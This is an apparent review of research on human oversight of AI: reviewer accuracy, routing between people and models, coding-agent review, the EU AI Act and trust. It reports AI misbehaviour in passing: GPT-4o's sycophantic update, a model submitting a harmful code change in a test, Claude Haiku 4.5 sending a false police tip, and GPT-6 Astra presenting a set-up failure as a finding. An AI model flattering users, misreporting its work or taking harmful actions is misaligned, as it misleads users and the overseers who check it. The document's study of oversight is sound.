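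For the third experiment, the researchers built a new display around the specification and linked every requirement to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with the original, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the original, a difference of two judgements out of 48. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the original.

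Judging by the published averages, participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display, so the two extra correct judgements with the new display came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display also raised participants' confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. This was higher than their confidence when they rejected one (4.2).

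Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers added the ticks by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement could have a tick when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The study had 12 participants, so all these estimates are rough. Many participants also used the browser to redo a task themselves, and people who use an agent to save time would probably check less.

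### When a reviewer adds something

Whether review is worthwhile depends on the alternative. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

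The results use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Every row of the table except the second compares people and AI working together with whichever did better alone.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| All experiments, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Experiments in which people did better alone than the AI | +0.46 |
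| Experiments in which the AI did better alone than people | −0.54 |
| Tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Tasks of creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. A developer can therefore truthfully say that AI improves doctors' accuracy even when the doctors make the AI's answers worse. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination showed a loss on decision tasks and a gain on creative tasks. The gain was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly different from the loss. The result for decisions is more relevant here because most review is a decision about whether to accept an output.

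Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the importance of relative skill with two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. The experiments had the same design but different tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right only 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%.

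The review formula implies that people caught at least 63% of the AI's errors on birds, since the error rate fell from 27% to 10%. On hotel reviews, they overturned at least 5% of its correct answers, since the error rate rose to 31%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, human review will tend to add less as AI systems become better than their reviewers, who will also need a lower false overturn rate for review to reduce errors.

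Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and argue that explanations help when people can learn from experience which ones to believe. Only 10 of the papers included conditions that gave participants the correct answer after each case. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). They tended to do better than that when participants had both explanations and feedback (g = +0.30), although the range of plausible values included zero.

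This fits the experiments on diagnosing a model's faults, where people seemed to do better when they could test their ideas. But no experiment in the 74 papers gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the gain may have another cause. Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. For example, a radiologist who accepts a wrong reading may learn of the mistake months later or not at all.

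## Experiments on giving reviewers help from AI

A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI can still improve the AI's results if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Combining their answers gains nothing if they miss the same 20, but if they miss different ones, at least one of them is right every time, and someone who always knew which to believe would score 100. Researchers call this potential complementarity, and they have tried two ways of using it. One is to give reviewers help from an AI before they judge. The other, called routing, is to collect the two answers separately and use software to choose between them.

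### How much people could add

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, put 3,957 questions to 416 paid raters and to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some questions asked whether an assistant's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous task. Others tested factual knowledge, reasoning or knowledge of different cultures. Three raters answered each question without help, three more with one kind of help, and another three with a second kind, giving nine judgements per question and 35,613 in total. The researchers treated each group of three as a committee and took its most common answer.

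The table compares the committees that had no help with Sonnet.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The opportunity is the share of questions that people get right and the model gets wrong, which is 12.7% here. The risk is the share that the model gets right and people get wrong, 15.5%, because switching to the human answer on those questions would introduce an error. A hypothetical oracle router, which picks the right answer whenever either the people or the model have it, would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%, far above Sonnet or the committees alone.

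If people's mistakes were independent of Sonnet's, the opportunity would be 62.5% × 34.7%, or 21.7%. The actual opportunity is smaller because many questions were hard for both. Even so, people complemented Sonnet better than Gemini did. On the held-out test questions, an oracle choosing between Sonnet and the committees would score 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for one choosing between Sonnet and Gemini.

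People and models also made different kinds of mistakes. On one group of robot tasks, the committees correctly refused 48 dangerous tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that the committees accepted. But the committees also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 1 that the committees accepted. Part of the committees' advantage on dangerous tasks therefore came from being more cautious in general.

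The 78.0% figure probably overstates what any real system could achieve. About half of the questions in the study had only two possible answers, and on those a coin toss would correct half of a model's errors. The oracle's score includes people's lucky guesses, which a real router couldn't identify. Shi and colleagues also left out datasets on which a model had scored 70% or more in a trial run, because they needed questions with room for improvement. On tasks that models nearly always get right, the possible gain will be much smaller.

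### What happened when people had help

For the first kind of help, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. The researchers hid Sonnet's ranking and confidence so that raters would not simply choose its top-ranked answer.

For the second kind, Gemini divided each question into subtasks and answered each subtask several times. If its answers to a subtask mostly agreed, it suggested an answer that the rater could edit. The rater answered the remaining subtasks, and Gemini either divided the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

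| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks shared with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy, all questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Where the model was right | about 76% → 84% | about 78% → 89% |
| Where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% → 7.1% | 13.2% → 8.0% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. With help, people agreed with the model more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, which lowered both the false overturn rate and the catch rate. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of all questions, and committees with its help answered 20.6% of those correctly, or 7.1% of the total. A perfect router could therefore reach only about 72.4% accuracy, compared with 78.0% when people worked without help.

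A team that wanted only the committee's final answer might reasonably use this help, since committees that shared subtasks with Gemini scored about a point higher than Gemini alone. But a team that relies on people to find the model's mistakes loses about four in ten of the corrections they would have made without the help.

Sonnet still influenced raters when its ranking was hidden. On deception questions where its first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time. One of these questions concerned a trading agent that bought shares after insider tips and told its manager that it had considered the tips. The reference answer was that the message was "not deceptive", and all three raters without help agreed. Sonnet's reason for "deceptive" was that the agent had tried to hide the true basis for the trade, while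 its reason for "not deceptive" mentioned only partial disclosure. All three raters who saw these candidates chose "deceptive", although they were less confident on average than the raters without help.

Sharing subtasks with a model often left people with little to do. On the questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks overall and all of them in 86.5% of sessions. Most raters were therefore checking the model's work, much as in ordinary review.

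Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not establish that the help caused the differences. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. On the robot tasks, for example, 11 people worked without help and 43 shared subtasks with Gemini. Each kind of help also came from only one model, so they can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

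Another complication is that neither helper could search the web, whereas the models answering alone could on two of the datasets. On one of these, a set of 300 factual questions, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, or about 79 correct answers. The net loss across the whole study was only about 32, so the small overall fall with candidate answers came entirely from this dataset. But this dataset can't explain most of the lost corrections, because Sonnet answering alone got fewer than a fifth of its test questions wrong.

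### Why routing gained so little

Even when people work without help, a person or system has to decide when to trust their answers. On 28.2% of questions, either Sonnet or the committee was right, but not both. The committees were right on 45% of these, so switching to the human answer on a random selection of them would lower accuracy slightly.

Shi and colleagues mostly used confidence to choose. For models, they tried measures such as stated confidence and agreement among five answers to the same question. If we pick one correct and one wrong answer at random, Sonnet's stated confidence ranks the correct one higher 73% of the time and Gemini's does so 68% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. For human committees, agreement among raters ranks the correct answer higher 64% of the time.

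The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, statistical adjustment, and pairing of people with a model. On average, routing scored 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, people or the model, even though the researchers chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results. This is a demanding comparison, because a developer would have to know in advance which source was better on each dataset. Across all 3,163 test questions, taking the more confident answer raised accuracy from 67.0% for Sonnet alone to 67.9%. This gain is less than a tenth of what the oracle would add.

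Confident errors caused much of the problem. On 39 dangerous robot tasks that the committees judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule kept Sonnet's answer. One rule fitted to Gemini's results always chose Gemini's answer and missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

Routing had even less room to improve accuracy in an earlier study. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. On the 952 test questions, the model scored 68.9% and committees scored 49.9%, and the opportunity was 8.9%. The best routing scored 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone, and the study was too small to distinguish that gain from chance. On the deception questions, the model's confidence predicted whether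 its answers were right no better than guessing.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Routing worked better on a narrower task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI searched the web for evidence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how many of the valid runs agreed.

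The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of people without help was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for people. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

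They then tried nine kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences, with different raters for each. The only kind that significantly improved accuracy was showing raters the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, without its reasoning or verdict. Individual raters scored 73.3% with this evidence and 69.3% without help. When the AI's verdict was right, the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

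Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, with raters reaching 84% to 86% accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, raters who saw them were significantly less accurate than people without help. This may be because the AI can find a useful passage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who see only the passage have to reach their own conclusion.

In a further round, majority votes by people who were shown evidence brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. This is not quite comparable with the earlier 89.3%, because the later round was open to people who had practised in previous ones. Later still, routing cases to practised people without help reached 90.3%, so practice may explain part of the two-point gain. By then, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.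 Help that works for newcomers may therefore need replacing as they gain experience.

### Researching an answer they have already seen

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who knows that an AI is usually right may start out believing its answer and then look for support. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always correct.

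In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after a conversation with GPT-3.5, which got three of the four right. People scored 71%, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all the model's answers. Half of them had first read arguments the model wrote for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong. That comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

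Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had drawn out contradictions or worked out the answer by asking in several ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that such questioning would be much less effective against a model that was wrong but consistent.

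People had far more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read a long answer by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%, while GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

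Jain and colleagues, by contrast, found that showing raters evidence helped. Their raters saw the evidence without a verdict, whereas the freelancers knew the AI's answer before they began looking. Seeing the answer first could explain the difference, but the freelancers' questions also needed more specialist knowledge, and none of these experiments varied only the order.

### Finding errors in published research

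In a more realistic test, reviewers had to find errors without anyone pointing to a particular answer. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, look for mistakes in its code and data, and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the paper or code themselves.

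| Average per team | No AI | ChatGPT as assistant | ChatGPT leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Major errors were those that could affect the paper's conclusions. Teams without AI found more than twice as many of them as teams with an AI assistant, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. Teams with an assistant reproduced the results almost as often as teams without AI, so a manager who looked only at reproduction would have missed the difference in major errors.

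The events took place between February and November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence of how many errors current models would find. They also don't show that teams trusted ChatGPT too much. Among the teams with an assistant, those that used it more tended to find more errors, although not to a statistically significant degree. Another possible explanation for finding fewer errors is that writing prompts might have left less time for reading code. The experiment does show that access to an AI can reduce the number of serious errors that skilled people find.

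### Designs that keep judgement independent

The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people who had no help.

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Subtasks, many already filled in (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
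| Evidence, reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | +13 to +15 | Significantly lower |
| Evidence only (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first two use committees and all questions, while the others use individual raters on questions where the AI had low confidence. The raters in Xu and colleagues' study also had little accuracy to lose on the questions that the model got wrong, because without help they were right on only about 19% of them.

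Showing reviewers the AI's evidence without its verdict is the best-supported form of help, since it helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The AI still has some influence because it chooses what to show. A deceptive model, or one that searched badly, could leave out the passage that mattered.

Showing reviewers several answers helps less reliably. It seemed to help in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where the model argued for each of two answers. In the larger study by Shi and colleagues, raters saw brief reasons for candidate answers that the model had already ranked. The ranking was hidden, but a weak reason can reveal which answer the model ranked highest. When Jain and colleagues showed raters two full arguments for opposite verdicts, they did about as well as people without help, perhaps because there was so much text that they ignored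 it.

Dividing a question into parts can remove what people need to judge. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to split up conversations in which an assistant might be behaving deceptively. For a conversation about gardening, the subtasks covered gardening but not whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. The combined answers were wrong on all 17 deception questions in the test. At least one person should therefore judge the whole conversation.

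The simplest way to keep a judgement independent is to record it before the person sees any help. Schlicker and colleagues found that this order did not improve people's final answers about heart sounds. But even if the person later changes their answer, the team can save the first one and compare it with the AI's. Disagreements could then go to a second reviewer who doesn't know which answer came from the AI. This takes more time than showing the AI's answer at once, and nobody in these studies tested the full procedure.

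If a team sends independent reviewers only the outputs on which an AI has low confidence, they can't correct confident errors like the 39 robot tasks that Sonnet got wrong five times out of five. The team could also send a random sample of confident outputs, without marking which ones they are. A sample of 200 with a true error rate of 2% would contain about four errors, enough to show that confident mistakes occur but too few to measure precisely how often reviewers catch them.

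## Evidence from systems in use

Some companies already have experts check a random sample of an AI's confident outputs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that businesses use, describes a company whose agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. A second model scores its confidence in each of the agent's answers, and experts check the low-confidence answers and a random share of the rest. For the study, the researchers interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

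Most teams that answered the study's question about evaluation methods had people checking their agents' outputs. Respondents could choose several methods, and 74% chose human evaluation, 52% chose evaluation by a language model, and 42% chose fixed rules. The 74% is the study's best-known figure, reported as the share of deployed agents that depend primarily on human evaluation, but the answers don't show that human checks mattered more than the others. Only 31 of the 86 respondents answered the question, so the figure represents about 23 systems, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 57% to 86%.

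Other results suggest that the teams had few alternatives to human review. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test cases with known answers. The team behind the insurance agent learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Teams also limited the harm an agent could do. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and one company's agent for investigating faults could write bug reports but not change the live system. If such systems have few accidents, the restrictions may be as much the reason as the reviewers. Pan and colleagues did not measure how many errors the reviewers caught.

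### How developers check coding agents

Interviews give more detail about what the checking involves. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and almost all 17 used coding agents several times a week.

The developers put in much of their effort before the agent wrote any code. They gave it standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split the work into small tasks. They rarely watched it work, probably because small tasks finish quickly. They did most of their checking afterwards, relying on four shortcuts.

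| Shortcut | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Check the plan instead of the code | The agent did what it had planned | The agent can misread something while following a sensible plan |
| Accept code that passes its tests | The tests cover everything that matters | Tests written by the agent can share its misunderstanding |
| Skim the summary and the main changes | Serious faults are easy to see | The agent's account of its work can be wrong |
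| Trust the agent on unfamiliar technology | The agent knows more than the developer | The developer is unlikely to notice an error |

Relying on the plan also misled participants in the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The last shortcut leads developers to check least carefully where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although different models often make the same errors.

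The developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, and another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations that nobody would depend on. But careful review took a lot of work, partly because an agent that fixes one fault may change other parts of the code, so the developer has to read everything again.

Developers can't report the errors they missed, so interviews can't show how well any of this works. These developers also had generous budgets and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Current agents can do much longer tasks, which leave more code to read at the end.

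### Hotline staff who overrode faulty scores

The developers often relied on the agent's own account of its work, but staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a separate source of information. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from public records about the family. The highest-risk calls also carried a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close them without an investigation.

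A software fault made some scores wrong. Database queries returned zeros for some inputs, so a score might not reflect a family's earlier contacts with the authorities. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

Workers investigated 66% of all flagged calls but only 57% of those that the software had flagged by mistake. Because the 66% includes the mistaken flags, the rate for correctly flagged calls must have been higher. Workers did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. When a call should have been flagged, workers were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12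 points too low.

The investigations support the workers' judgement. Among investigated calls in the same 11 to 15 range, social workers provided services in more than half of the cases with understated scores and in 15% of the others. Nobody visited the families whose calls the workers had closed, so the data can't show how many at-risk children the workers missed.

The workers had information and experience that the software lacked. They had heard what the caller said, and they could open the family's records, which still contained the correct information. They knew how to read those records because they had made these decisions for years before the score existed. Their errors were therefore partly independent of the software's. Participants in the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, had only a single recording to judge from.

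Workers did take the tool into account. They investigated 58% of the calls that met the rule for a flag before the county introduced it, and 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people who are free to contradict a system can limit the damage from its faults, but they could not test which features of the hotline made this possible. They also ask whether new staff who have never worked without a score would do as well.

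These percentages don't measure how often workers caught the software's mistakes, because a "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the software should have calculated, and some wrongly flagged calls may have deserved an investigation anyway. A fault might also have been harder to spot if the model had given too much weight to correct but misleading records, since workers who looked at the same records could have made the same mistake.

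The workers apparently corrected individual decisions without discovering the software fault, so the wrong scores continued until the county found and repaired it.

### How much review a system needs

Organisations also have to decide how many outputs to send to reviewers. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to work this out from a system's test results. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. A simple rule then accepted the more confident answers and sent the rest to human review.

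If the rule accepts a share c of the answers, a of those are right, and h of the reviewed answers are right after review, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

ca + (1 − c)h

The researchers assumed that h was 90%, since the study only replayed saved answers and no clinician reviewed them. They used half of the questions to choose each system's confidence threshold, aiming for 81% reliability to leave a margin above their target of 76%. A system qualified if its results on the other half gave them 95% confidence that its reliability was at least 76%.

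| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Answers sent to review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy of the answers accepted without review | 84% | 78% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system still qualifies | 67.7% | 80.5% |

The third row follows from the formula, which for Sonnet 5 gives 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9 = 0.856. The two systems were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, its confidence was higher for the right one 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. If the rule had picked answers for review at random, either system would have needed about 48% of its answers reviewed to reach 81%.

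The gap between 29.6% and 39.2% shows a possible difference rather than a typical one, because the researchers chose two systems with similar accuracy and different confidence scores. Both systems also ended up well above the target, so the two shares don't correspond to exactly the same reliability. Many systems used only a few confidence levels, which left few possible thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five and could qualify only by sending every answer to review. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence scores were more informative. Yet Qwen needed 61.9% of its answers reviewed, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold was much stricter than necessary.

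The assumption about reviewers matters more, because the rule sends them the hardest cases. If Sonnet 5 was as accurate on the second half of the questions as on the first, about 51 of the 111 answers it sent to review were already right. To get 90% of the 111 right, reviewers would have to correct about 49 of the other 60 without spoiling any right ones. Reviewers who performed like the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment would get only about 62% right, below the 67.7% Sonnet 5 needs to qualify. This comparison is rough because the tasks are different. An organisation should measure its own reviewers on the cases they will receive before it relies on such a calculation.

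### Grading everyday work by hand

Software could score the clinical questions because they had reference answers, but much professional work has no single correct answer, so people have to judge its quality. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a model's score as the share of requirements its work met, using the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

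In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 65%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The two measures had also disagreed about earlier versions in October. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GPT-6 Astra was then ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two were level when graded by hand.

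People can notice faults that a benchmark score does not show. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A grader had to understand the experiment to see that the finding came from a mistake in the set-up. Replacing the graders with AI would be risky, since in the November tests the models ranked their own output above better human work.

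A model that scored 65% could not necessarily do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every October output if an employee had submitted it, and none of the six models in November met the employee standard on any task. Hand-grading can also justify less checking. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

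These results come from one employer and a small number of tasks. The October round had 11, so if a model's score on one task rose from 40% to 90%, its average would rise by 4.5 points. A 17-point gap is large by comparison, but another employer with different tasks might rank the models differently.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Evaluating a model before release is useful only if the developer acts on the findings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how this happened.

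The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had already admitted in its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The explanation fits the amplification theorem of Shapira and colleagues, but several things changed at once, and OpenAI calls its account an early assessment.

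Before the release, the automated test results generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and the testers' vague doubts. It released the update because the users had responded well, and it later described the decision as "the wrong call". After two days of monitoring, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

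Users' approval influenced both the training and the decision to release. A model that has learned to please users will probably do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased, so the trial was a poor check for sycophancy. The expert testers were a better check because they compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when user trials went well. This is a sensible response, but one incident can't show how reliable the testers' doubts are. If they had also felt uneasy about earlier updates that caused no trouble, a rule letting them block releases would have stopped those too.

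### Two incidents in July 2026

During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model submitted a harmful code change to a real software project, and a human reviewer stopped the change before it did any harm.

In the other case, nobody stopped Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, from sending a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Reports by Anthropic and Fortune in October 2026 show that the company took two months to detect and report the tip.

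The outcomes differed partly because people became involved at different points. A proposed code change normally does nothing until someone accepts it, so a reviewer could reject it. A web form takes effect as soon as the agent submits it, so a later check can only limit the damage. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in its internal evaluations, which prevents this kind of error without relying on anyone to notice it.

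The speed of detection also depended on who saw the output. OpenAI recognised its problem within days because so many people were using the new model and could complain. A single false tip affects few people, and those who receive it may be unable to tell that an AI sent it.

### What incidents leave out

Incidents can show that a certain failure is possible and sometimes how it happened, but not how often review works, because the news rarely covers errors that reviewers corrected.

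Suppose one company's AI produces 1,000 harmful outputs a year and its reviewers stop 900 of them. Another company's AI produces 100, and its reviewers stop none. Each company lets 100 harmful outputs through. If outsiders notice one in ten of those, each company has ten public incidents, even though the catch rate is 90% at the first and zero at the second.

A reported success is no more informative about the rate. The harmful code change was discovered in a test that researchers were studying. We cannot infer from it how many similar changes reviewers elsewhere have accepted, because a successful attack of this kind may remain hidden for a long time. Companies also decide which internal failures to publish, so a company with many reported incidents may simply be more open than its competitors.

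To estimate a catch rate, an organisation has to record what the AI proposed and what the reviewer decided, then have someone else check a random sample of the outputs that the reviewer accepted. Allegheny County kept the displayed scores and the workers' decisions, and the correct scores could still be calculated, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could study errors that nobody had reported. The county also chose to disclose the fault, and the researchers say such disclosure is uncommon.

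### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, education and policing. Ordinary chatbots and coding agents do not automatically belong to it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, the people in charge must be able to:

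- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button.

The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where people use it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

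Article 14 requires conditions that make good review possible, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could give its reviewers training, clear information and the power to override the system, and those reviewers might still miss many of its errors, as some doctors with AI training did. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the law to conflict with developers' time-saving shortcuts.

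Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Organisations should therefore check the dates in the current version of the Act.

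## Experiments and surveys on trust

Human oversight under the EU AI Act is meant to encourage people and organisations to adopt AI as well as to reduce risk, as *Human oversight of AI*, a review article in In-Mind, points out. A human reviewer can encourage adoption by improving a system's results or by making people more comfortable with results that haven't improved.

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will help them when the outcome is uncertain, and reliability is how often the system is right. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with reliability. Calibration can get worse if a hospital hires a doctor who approves everything its AI proposes, because patients may trust the results more while the error rate stays the same. It also gets worse if the AI improves and nobody notices, because reliability rises while trust does not.

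### Correcting a face detector

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested how correcting a system affects people's trust in it. The researchers showed 153 online workers three rounds of 30 photographs, with boxes around the faces that an AI had supposedly found. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, and 18 of the 90 pictures contained a mistake, either a missed face or a box where there was no face. Accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

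About half of the participants corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections, and added a 45-second pause between rounds to make this believable. The others only marked each picture as right or wrong and had no reason to think the system would use their answers. Neither group's feedback changed the system.

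After each round, participants estimated how accurate the system had been. At the end, they rated on a seven-point scale whether the system performed reliably, whether its outputs were as good as a highly competent person's, and whether it was easy to follow what it did. The average of these three ratings was the measure of trust.

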